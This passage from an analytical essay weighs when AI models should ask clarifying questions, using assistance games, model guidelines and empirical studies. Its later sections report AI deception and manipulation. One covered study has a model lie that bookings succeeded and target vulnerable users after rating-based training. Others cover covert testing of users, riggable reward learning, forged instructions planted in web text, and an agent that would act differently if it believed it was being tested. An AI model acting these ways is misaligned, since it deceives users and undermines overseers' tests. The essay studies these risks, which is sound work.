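| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Archive at once | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7 |
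| Ask, then delete only if she agrees | 8 − question cost |

The assistant should never delete without asking, as OpenAI says. But it should ask only if the burden on her of answering is less than 1, and otherwise archive the messages and tell her where they are. In OpenAI's approved answer, the assistant proposes archiving and also asks for permission, which is more cautious than necessary on these figures. Unsubscribing her from newsletters may justify asking, since a missed newsletter is harder to recover than an archived email.

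The match extends to OpenAI's broader aim for its models to understand people's intentions and values, the two things θ can stand for. When OpenAI tells its models to allow for a user forgetting to type "not", it in effect gives them a user model in which people make typing errors.

However, neither company states any probabilities or quantifies the user's loss from being asked a question, so it is too easy to match their guidance to the claim. Suppose the user loses 20 units of value from a wrong guess. If she loses 1 unit from a question, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If she loses 4 units, it should ask only above 20%. An assistant with a 10% chance of being wrong should ask in the first case and guess in the second, and both are compatible with asking "as appropriate". A defender of the claim can usually pick a prior and a loss per question that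 fit whatever the guidance recommends.

A better test is whether the recommended behaviour changes when the numbers do, and for ordinary ambiguity it does. OpenAI wants more caution as mistakes become harder to undo, and both companies want fewer questions when the likely reading is obvious. An assistant designed as a player in an assistance game would adjust in the same directions, so the two designs differ little on whether to ask what "old" means.

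Even here, OpenAI's guidance doesn't fully match the game. When some uncertainty remains, OpenAI tells an agent to make reasonable assumptions while "ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios". Suppose a user asks for a table for dinner with a client and can't be reached. A famous steakhouse is worth 10 if the client eats meat and −5 if he doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that he does. A place with a broad menu is worth 6 either way. The assistant in the game books the steakhouse, because its expected value is higher, at 8.5. Under OpenAI's wording, it should probably book the place with the broad menu, because it is quite plausible that the client is vegetarian. This standard is more cautious than maximizing expected value, and arguably better for an assistant whose 90% estimate may be badly wrong.

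OpenAI's prior is also only partly an estimate of what users want. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness, the pursuit of truth and human flourishing, unless there is evidence to the contrary. That may be accurate for most people, but OpenAI doesn't present it as a finding, and seems to have chosen it partly because of the kind of assistant it wants to build.

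### Rules that the numbers can't change

The claim fails most clearly for the agreed scope. The agent must stay within the budget for the London trip even if waiting for an answer will lose the booking. But the assistant in the game would be justified in exceeding a budget if it were confident enough and the delay were long enough.

A defender of assistance games could reply that a strict limit is worth the extra questions because it makes people willing to delegate. Suppose delegating a trip benefits a user by 50. With a strict limit, one trip in 20 needs an extra question that reduces her benefit by 10, so the average benefit is 49.5. A flexible limit avoids these questions, but on one trip in 100 the agent wrongly overspends and she loses 30, so the average is 49.7. That is slightly better, but if the flexible limit deters even one user in 100 from delegating, its average falls to 49.2,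 below the strict limit's.

The figures are invented, but the reply is good. It fits the original two-sided game, in which the user adapts to the assistant, better than it fits the simplified version with a fixed user model. The disagreement remains, because the reply has the designer do the calculation in advance and forbids the agent to redo it during a task.

OpenAI treats simulations in a similar way. A model must act as though its side effects are real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if it suspects that it is in a test. This is a root-level rule in the 2026 edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it. Suppose an agent is 95% sure it is being tested, and wiping a database would save 2 units of work but lose 30 if the database is real. The expected loss is only 1.5 units, less than the work saved, so the agent would wipe the database if it relied on that estimate. OpenAI's rule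 requires it to count the full loss of 30 and leave the database alone. OpenAI's reason is that consistent behaviour in training, testing and use lets it measure whether the model is safe. A developer learns little from a test if the model takes risks in it only because it guesses that nothing is at stake.

Other rules restrict what counts as permission. Under the October 2025 edition, an agent may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. When a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what she could say to him, but may "in no circumstances" message him on its own initiative. In an assistance game, a strong enough hint can have the same effect as an instruction, because both are evidence about θ, but OpenAI doesn't accept hints for these actions, however strong.

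A recent change brings the guidance closer to an assistance game, but the same distinction limits it. Until October 2026, the principle about controlling side effects was at root level, so users couldn't override it. OpenAI has now moved it to user level, which Mowshowitz regrets. A user who doesn't care about backups can now tell the model to skip them. But only an explicit instruction can override a principle at this level, so the model can't treat the fifty backups she has deleted unopened as permission.

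## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

When no rule determines whether to ask a clarifying question, the assistant has to judge for itself. One objection to designing assistants to stay uncertain is that they would annoy users by asking questions constantly, since every request leaves something unspecified. For example, a user who wants her old promotional emails deleted hasn't said how old they must be, whether receipts count, or what to do with the message she starred in March, and each answer she gives will leave something else open.

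As with the off switch, when consulting the user has drawbacks, the assistant should do it only if it expects the benefit to outweigh them. The expected benefit of her answer is called the value of information, and it can be tiny even when the assistant is very unsure.

### The same doubt with different stakes

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that it has understood the request. Handling the inbox the way the user wants is worth 10 to her. Asking a question always reveals what she meant but reduces that value by 1, so asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

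The value of acting at once depends on whether the user can undo a mistake. If the messages go to a bin, she can complain and get them back with a loss of 2. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 9.8, so the assistant should go ahead. If deletion is permanent and losing the wrong messages is worth −100, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the assistant should ask.

The assistant is equally uncertain in both cases. With the bin, it should ask only if its confidence is below 50%, but with permanent deletion it should ask unless its confidence is above 99%. A common method is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, but on these figures no single level suits both cases.

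Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the general rule:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The sum is over the possible answers, and the assistant asks its question when the result is greater than the question's cost. If deleted emails go to the bin, the question is worth 10 − 9.8 = 0.2. If deletion is permanent, the assistant's best option without asking is to leave the inbox alone, which has a value of 0, so the question is worth 10.

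OpenAI's guidance recognises that an assistant has no reason to ask about a doubt that wouldn't change what it does. Suppose half the users who make this request want to free up space and half just like a tidy inbox, and the assistant would delete the same messages for both. Asking her which she wants would resolve a full bit of uncertainty, in information-theory terms, but wouldn't affect which messages it deletes. There may be only a 10% chance that she still needs something in the folder, so asking about that would resolve less than half a bit, but it could save her flight voucher.

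An assistant should sometimes ask even when it knows what the user will say. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists changing what the agent has permission to do as one way an answer can have value. An agent that is sure its user would approve a payment may still need her "yes" before it can pay.

### From a calendar assistant to chatbots

This approach to interruptions is much older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a program that read each message a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails. Depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

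Whether a program should wait, act or ask depends on how likely the user is to want the calendar opened. Suppose each outcome is scored from 0 to 1. Leaving her alone scores 1 if she doesn't want the calendar and 0.25 if she does. Opening it scores 1 if she wants it and 0.5 if she doesn't. A program that can only act or wait should act when the probability that she wants the calendar is above 40%. If it can also ask, and a question lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores 0.9 whatever she wants. The program should then wait below about 13%, ask between 13% and 80%, and act above 80%. If a question lowers the score by more than 0.3, asking is never the best option, however uncertain the program is.

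Horvitz also suggested ways to make wrong guesses and unwanted questions less disruptive. When LookOut couldn't identify a meeting time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. If she ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then displayed an apology and disappeared. He advised designers to consider whether the user is busy, and to delay a service until it would distract her less.

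The first chatbots asked too few questions, which is the opposite of the fault in the annoyance objection. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues had a language model classify 600 real queries from a public collection, and by its classification more than 23% lacked something important for a good answer. One, for example, asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming a city. GPT-4 usually answered even these queries straight away or, less often, hedged with a long reply covering many cases. Herlihy and colleagues suspected that developers had caused this by collecting ratings of single replies, as Laidlaw and colleagues later argued too. They also considered a chatbot that asks about everything before it answers, which would learn the most about its user, but they thought no rational user would put up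 with it.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so those results are dated. Dong and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the value-of-information rule. In one test, the assistant had to either identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real patient's chat with a doctor, for a reward of 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. In the medical task, the assistant kept asking questions for several rounds after one that used a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

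The researchers also tuned rival methods separately for each question cost, and the rule matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions came in a series of tests with Gemini. The rule did best relative to its rivals at a cost of 0.05 per question, scoring 5.01 against 3.65. At 0.10 it lost by 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when an assistant that never asked anything would have scored 0. The rule could have chosen not to ask, so with accurate estimates it should not have averaged below 0. It must have overestimated how much the answers would help. The language model's probabilities are a likely cause, since they were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. An assistant that makes this error asks too many questions, which hurts users most when their time is most valuable.

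### Simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the most thorough version of this idea so far, a system called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. There was a film in 1947, a remake in 1994 and several television versions. REVOIR then works as follows:

1. A language model lists five readings of the question and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores to add up to one, which gives it a rough posterior.
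2. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it imagines what a user with each reading in mind would reply, and revises its scores in light of the reply.
3. For each imagined reply, it drafts the answer it would then give and estimates how good that answer would be under each reading. The average of these estimates, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and replying, is the value of asking.
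4. It also drafts an answer from what it believes now and estimates its value in the same way. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it adds what it expects to gain from a second attempt, minus the cost to her of writing the correction.
5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise answers.

In step 4, the program estimates the probability that she will correct it as one minus the probability it assigns to its leading reading. If it assigns 60% to the 1947 film, it estimates a 40% chance of a correction.

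The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions like this one, with one language model playing the user and grading the final answer from 0 to 1. With a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering at once scored 0.49. An assistant that had seen the correct answer and only had to reword it scored 0.62, a realistic ceiling. REVOIR scored 0.54 with about two questions per conversation and 0.55 with five or six. A variant that differed only in treating reduced uncertainty as valuable in itself asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. Sampling 20 responses, taking a vote on whether to ask and picking the best of the majority scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.56, but used more than three times as much computation.

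### When the user can correct the answer

In those tests, the conversation ended with the assistant's answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran tests in which the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what she had meant. Going by the email example, the assistant should then ask less, because its mistakes are easy to correct, and REVOIR did. At its most generous setting for message length, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6, the user made 1.3 corrections, and the answers were slightly better. At the strictest setting, it asked 1.0 questions instead of 1.9, but the user again made 1.3 corrections, so questions and corrections together rose slightly. A rival method that asked until it was confident enough went from about 4 questions to 10, and still needed 2 corrections.

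Like the safe guesses that OpenAI recommends, this works only if the user notices the mistakes. In the email example, suppose a mistake that she misses ends up worth −20 because the bin empties itself after a month. If she notices a fraction *n* of mistakes, acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (8*n* − 20(1 − *n*)) = 7 + 2.8*n*

This is better than asking only if she would notice more than about 71% of them.

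A small study suggests that this is a real concern. Nine people from the researchers' university read logged conversations and played the user, after being told what the user had meant. They agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. In ten of the other 17, the simulated user rejected an answer that the person accepted. The researchers found six such answers that looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If real users also let such answers pass, REVOIR relies too much on corrections, though someone with a real question might be more alert than a volunteer playing a part.

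### A cook with hidden preferences

The second test was closer to learning what someone values. The assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of a user's preferences that the result satisfied. The ranges below cover both new users and those who supplied the researchers' examples and training data.

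| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 43–44% | about 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | about 2 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences already | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before starting to cook and its rivals could ask along the way. The always-asking model didn't have the examples, so it is fairer to compare it with the version of REVOIR that also lacked them. That version performed roughly as well as the always-asking model with a tenth as many questions.

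REVOIR's results depend partly on how it represents preferences, not only on its rule for when to ask. One version assigned probabilities to complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as a model prompted to reason before each step. REVOIR did well when it kept a separate probability for each preference, much as the Minecraft assistant did for each block. This made its questions more useful because each could target a single preference it was unsure about.

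The result is also less informative about annoyance than it seems. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a question in the kitchen at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. With a penalty that small, a user would be better off answering 19 questions to gain one percentage point. REVOIR stopped after about two because it no longer expected the answers to help, not because more questions would annoy the user. In the first test, messages carried no penalty as long as the assistant used no more than 100 words or the user no more than 50 (they also tried higher limits). The researchers later checked what would happen if each question or correction reduced the score by a fixed amount. With each method at its best setting, REVOIR scored highest once that amount exceeded 0.008, or 0.002 when the user could correct answers. So it seems good at avoiding useless questions,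 which must make up a large part of what annoys people. The experiments are weaker evidence about how it would handle questions that are useful but tiresome.

### Thinking longer, or answering everything

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model with longer to think would work out for itself when a question is worth asking. They had GPT-5.4-mini reason in writing before each step and let it choose whether to ask or answer. When they set its reasoning effort above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't steadily improve. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. They think the models use the extra reasoning mostly to compose a better answer, and little of it to consider whether they need to know more. These were all small, cheap models, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest ones.

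With more than minimal reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly, covering several readings of the question, than with any method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, it named the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions. The grader didn't deduct for length or for covering readings the user hadn't meant, so the scores don't reflect the time she would spend reading the extra material. A handful of names takes little time to read, so such an answer is probably better than a question. An assistant can't cover several readings this way when it has to act, because it can't both delete the receipts and keep them.

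### Questions that only pay off together

REVOIR evaluates each question as if the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose archiving the promotions is worth 7. Deleting them is worth 10 if the user has both used her voucher and saved her receipts, but −20 otherwise, and each condition has a 50% chance of being true. If the assistant asks about the voucher and she says she has used it, deletion is still only 50% likely to be safe, so it is worth −5 on average. The assistant would archive the messages whatever she said, so REVOIR values the question at zero, and the same is true of asking only about the receipts.

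Asking about both would lead to a safe deletion a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75. The assistant would need 1.5 questions on average, because a "no" to the first makes the second pointless, so the plan is worthwhile if each question reduces the value by less than 0.5. Here the assistant could avoid the problem by asking both questions in one message. That is harder when the second question depends on the first answer, as it often does in a long project.

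Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limit and two others. REVOIR can't yet mix questions freely with task steps, as a coding agent must, and nobody has tested it in live conversations with real users. They did test it with an inattentive simulated user who replied with something like "just go with your best guess" one time in five. REVOIR kept most of its advantage even though its user model didn't include this behaviour, but real people will have habits that are harder to anticipate.

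### What people do when they are unsure

There is also some evidence about how people decide whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as serving in a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask which kind the customer wanted. When the bar had four drinks of each kind, people asked more often if customers were equally likely to want either kind than if nearly all preferred one. When it had only two of each, this uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. This is the same trade-off as with Gemini's long answers, except that these people took account of how long the list would be.

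In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask for clarification or to act on an instruction. In one scenario, a friend wants a pot from the cabinet, and there are one, two or three closed cabinets. Going from one possible reading of an instruction to two raised the rating for asking by an estimated 20 points out of 100, and a third made no further difference. Making a mistake more serious, from opening the wrong cabinet to something like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only 4 or 5 points. People took the stakes into account, but much less than in the email calculation, and their ratings depended mostly on whether there was any doubt about what the instruction meant.

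That somewhat supports the annoyance objection, since a model that imitates people might ask whenever it is unsure. But asking had almost no downside in these imaginary situations, and the participants were asking the questions, while people who have to answer them may judge differently whether they are worth asking.

The largest body of evidence on people who are asked clarifying questions is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The software vendor Cosmic puts the rates on those tasks at 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for interruptions. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude can partly recognise when it is uncertain,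 but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would ask more often during them.

Few of these stops were about what a request meant. By Claude's own classification, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Of users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude might have gotten some of this information earlier with a well-timed question, so it may have asked too few questions in some places and too many in others.

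The best clue to how much interruptions burden users is how their habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. They seem to switch from approving actions in advance to correcting mistakes afterwards, which is the better policy in the email calculation when mistakes are easy to fix, as software mistakes often are. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its programming interface were irreversible.

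This is still indirect evidence. A request to approve a command is different from a question about what the user wants, and some users may just have taken a while to change a default setting that requires approval. Anthropic also compared newer users with more experienced ones, who may be doing different work.

### Who decides what a question costs

People who accept the rule can still think that assistants ask far too much or far too little, depending on the cost they assign to a question. A rough figure is often enough. In the email example, any cost between 0.2 and 10 means the assistant should act if the messages go to a bin and ask if deletion is permanent. The exact figure matters for questions of middling value, which are common in long projects.

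Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would let the user decide how much of a burden a question is, by saying how many words she is willing to read and write per message. Few users are likely to bother, so most will get the developer's default, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure in its guidelines. A developer that advertises how long its agent can work unaided also has a reason to overstate this burden.

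The assistant could instead learn the cost from how each user responds, which would make it part of θ. This revives the dispute about authority. Suppose a user says "don't ask me anything until it's finished", and the assistant then finds that the next step would permanently delete messages she may need. In an assistance game, her instruction is evidence that the cost of asking her is high. If the assistant puts that cost at 5 and the value of the answer at 10, it asks anyway. An instruction-following assistant would skip the deletion without asking and tell her at the end. Dong and colleagues lean towards following the instruction, writing that users should be able to decline questions or go ahead without clarification. Leaving the messages alone does her little harm here, so following her instruction seems better. That would be harder to defend if every option, including stopping, risked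 serious damage.

Measuring how much a question burdens the user is a separate problem. Herlihy and colleagues used the length of the reply as a stand-in. Dong and colleagues applied a fixed penalty per question, but called modelling mental effort accurately a major open challenge. Neither measure accounts for Horvitz's point about timing. If a coding agent asks a question two minutes after its user leaves for lunch, it loses an hour if it has to wait for her, but no time if it can work on something else. Length is also a poor guide when a question is intrusive. A short question about someone's medical symptoms may bother her more than a long one about file formats.

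Researchers could try to infer how burdensome people find a question from their choices. Suppose one action in 200 goes wrong, each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, and a user turns off the approval prompts that would have caught the mistakes. Each prompt was saving her three seconds on average, so she would apparently rather lose three seconds than answer a prompt. But the inference fails if she has misjudged the risk or never thought about it.

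We also don't know whether annoyance builds up with each question. Suppose an assistant has ten doubts, and resolving each is worth 2 to the user. If every question causes 1 unit of annoyance, the assistant should ask all ten and leave her 10 better off. But if the annoyance starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.4 with each question, all ten would cause 22 units, and she would be 2 worse off than if the assistant had never asked. It should then stop after four or five questions, and choose the ones that matter most. On the other hand, people may come to mind questions less if they see that the answers prevent mistakes. Whether annoyance builds up matters more for someone who runs several agents at once, because each agent may count only its own questions and treat the tenth interruption of her morning as the first.

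## Whether asking invites manipulation

Even a question that doesn't annoy a user can harm her by steering her answer. An assistant that asks "Shall I clear out all this old junk for you?" will probably get permission to delete emails more often than one that asks "Do you still need anything in your Promotions folder?", and it will then act on what looks like the user's own wish. Critics of assistance games can argue that an assistant that learns from users' answers has an incentive to influence them.

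Asking a user what she wants raises three problems. The assistant may shape her answer through its wording, the options it offers or what it leaves out. The user or an outsider may give the assistant false evidence about what she wants. Being asked about a preference may also change it, even if everyone is honest.

### Why a shared goal favours honest questions

Proponents of assistance games can reply that the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's answers. Its reward depends on her preferences, θ, which were fixed before the conversation began. Talking her into a different answer doesn't change θ and leaves the assistant with worse information about it.

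In the off-switch example, where deleting the folder had a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20, asking a rational user first was worth 8. Now suppose half of the users who still need something in the folder say "yes" to the leading question, out of haste or politeness. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6, so the leading wording lowers the assistant's expected reward by 2. An assistant trained on approval would lose no reward if the user never noticed that something she needed was gone.

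*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about error messages. An assistant tries to install software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the expected value rises from 0 to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. The paper contrasts this with earlier work showing that RLHF can reward a system for hiding them.

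The reply assumes that θ stays fixed, that the assistant's reward really depends on θ, and that the assistant's user model captures how wording affects answers. If the model predicts the same answer however the question is phrased, the assistant has no reason to avoid the leading version.

### When the answer becomes the goal

A deployed assistant never sees θ, so its developer needs a procedure for turning what people say into a goal. If what they say creates the goal instead of revealing it, the assistant may gain by influencing what they say. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a procedure riggable.

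In one example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor brings 1 if medicine is the goal. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother. It does so even if asking her carries a penalty of 1, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. The penalty applies whichever career is the goal, so the child accepts a lower reward under both goals to end up with the easier one.

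A riggable procedure can also give an agent a reason not to ask. In a computer simulation of the same example, both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asks one of them, it treats the two goals as equally likely. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its score, so it calculates that going straight for the banker's money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would leave it with the doctor's reward of 1 at most. It therefore learns not to ask, and its true score is −0.1. An observer might mistake such an agent for a considerate assistant that avoids bothering people.

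Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal it learns depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. For example, if both parents know the right career for a child and always agree, the child gains nothing by choosing which one to ask. The assistance game as defined has this property, because the user's answer is evidence about a θ that already exists. Rigging becomes possible when a developer replaces θ with something the assistant can affect.

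For example, a developer might score an assistant on how well its work matches the last version of the request the user confirmed. A full report would score 7, because it is hard to do well, and a one-page summary would score 10. If the assistant asks "Would a one-page summary do?" and the user says yes, it gains 3 points, even if the summary is worth only 2 to the user.

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this by scoring their Minecraft assistant against the true blueprint, but a developer working from real users' answers would not have one. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet people want to be able to correct their assistants.

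### Hiding things for the user's benefit

Even an assistant rewarded for achieving the user's true goal may have reason to control what she sees. Emmons and colleagues study observation interference, in which the assistant gives the user less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given.

Hiding information from a user sometimes helps her. In one example, a user lists the available versions of a program, only some of which work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't tell her, so it removes the others from the list, and she picks a version that works. If she knows that the assistant filters the list, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one.

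Withholding detail can also help a user who makes mistakes. In another example, she chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume, as in the off-switch analysis, that people choose more carefully when more is at stake. With the manual, she picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, averaging 3.86. With the summary, she treats the difference as 4, the average of the two, and picks correctly 98% of the time, averaging 3.93. The gain is tiny and depends on the model of human error.

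In a third, more troubling example, a user is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors, and only a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Neither machine is built for graphics processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant disguises one as a graphics machine, sees which she picks, and uses the result to schedule her later jobs. It deceives her to learn her preferences, even though its goal is to satisfy them.

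Emmons and colleagues prove that if the user and the assistant can communicate freely, they can do as well as possible without any interference. In this example, the assistant could ask what kind of machine she usually needs. But the proof leaves out the burden of communication, and they point out that asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome. The burden that discourages an assistant from asking can therefore also give it a reason to test its user covertly. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the reward reflect how much the user minds being deceived, or forbid deception.

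### What language models have learned to do

These results describe ideal players, but there is also evidence from trained models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations had about 128,000 different starting points and covered personal problems, ticket bookings, risky decisions and politics.

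Within a few rounds of training, the model was behaving badly in all four settings. In the booking conversations, its booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. So the model learned to claim it had booked the ticket. It also learned to misuse questions, sometimes requesting more details as though nothing had gone wrong and sometimes asking whether the user was sure she wanted to visit New York in such weather.

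In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, but still gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them.

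Similar effects appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the users were simulated, some rather unrealistically. The reward was also the user's rating, so the experiment doesn't show that a model rewarded for satisfying θ would learn the same tricks. It does show that a model may ask a clarifying question to avoid a bad rating, so evaluators can't assume that a model that asks more questions is doing so to learn what the user wants.

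In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far newer models can use the options they present to steer real people. They had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored.

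| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. The steering had little measurable effect on satisfaction. Readers in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points when the researchers revealed the persuasion. If an assistant had asked these readers afterwards whether they were happy with their choice, most would have said yes.

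Salvi and colleagues had told the models to persuade. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way, so the study is evidence of their ability to persuade more than their inclination to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts such as professional canvassers and championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, so it may be smaller for a one-line question.

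Even honest questions can affect how carefully people check an assistant's work. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and received a recommendation that respected their answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, one might respect the user's wish to install the lock herself but propose a two-week delivery when she needed it within a week.

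People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent less time reviewing a recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than one elsewhere (43%).

Some of this extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the program chose preferences at random when the assistant hadn't asked about them, so asking led to recommendations that suited people better. But if the figures carry over to ordinary use, questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of an assistant's mistakes to reduce the number that get past the user, since 0.75 × 52% = 39%. An assistant that ignores this extra acceptance when deciding whether to ask a question will ask too often.

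### Evidence from the wrong person

An assistant that treats words as evidence of what its user wants also needs to know who wrote them. Suppose the inbox assistant finds the sentence "Forward all my receipts to this address", and only one user in a thousand wants such forwarding. A user who wanted it might write the sentence with probability 0.5, and one who didn't might write it by mistake with probability 0.0001. If the assistant knows that the user wrote it, the probability that she wants the forwarding rises from 0.1% to about 83%. An outsider trying to get her receipts would write the sentence whether or not she wanted them forwarded, so if the assistant knows that an outsider wrote it, the probability stays at 0.1%.

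Small errors about a message's source can add up. Suppose the assistant treats each message as only 10% more likely if the user wants the forwarding than if she doesn't. An outsider who sends a hundred messages then multiplies the odds by about 13,800, raising the assistant's estimate from 0.1% to 93%. With a better user model, the assistant would recognise the hundred messages as one person's campaign, but that model would have to include people who try to fool the assistant, and the standard two-player game leaves them out.

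OpenAI's ranking of sources makes this estimate unnecessary. Web pages and other outside text have no authority, so forged requests in them authorise nothing, however many there are. The assistant can still learn facts from these sources, such as that an airline has cancelled a flight, and it can use the user's old emails to work out what she probably means by a request. But it takes permission only from people entitled to give it. The ranking doesn't help it recognise those people, so someone using the user's unlocked laptop would have all her authority.

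A sincere answer can also come from the wrong person. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the mother's answer is the correct one, but the agent treats the parents as interchangeable and asks the father, who is nearer. It expects an average reward of 5.2 but actually averages 2.45, because the parents disagree half the time. Asking the mother would have earned it 5.0. An office assistant could make the same mistake if it relied on whichever colleague replied first to find out what a client wants.

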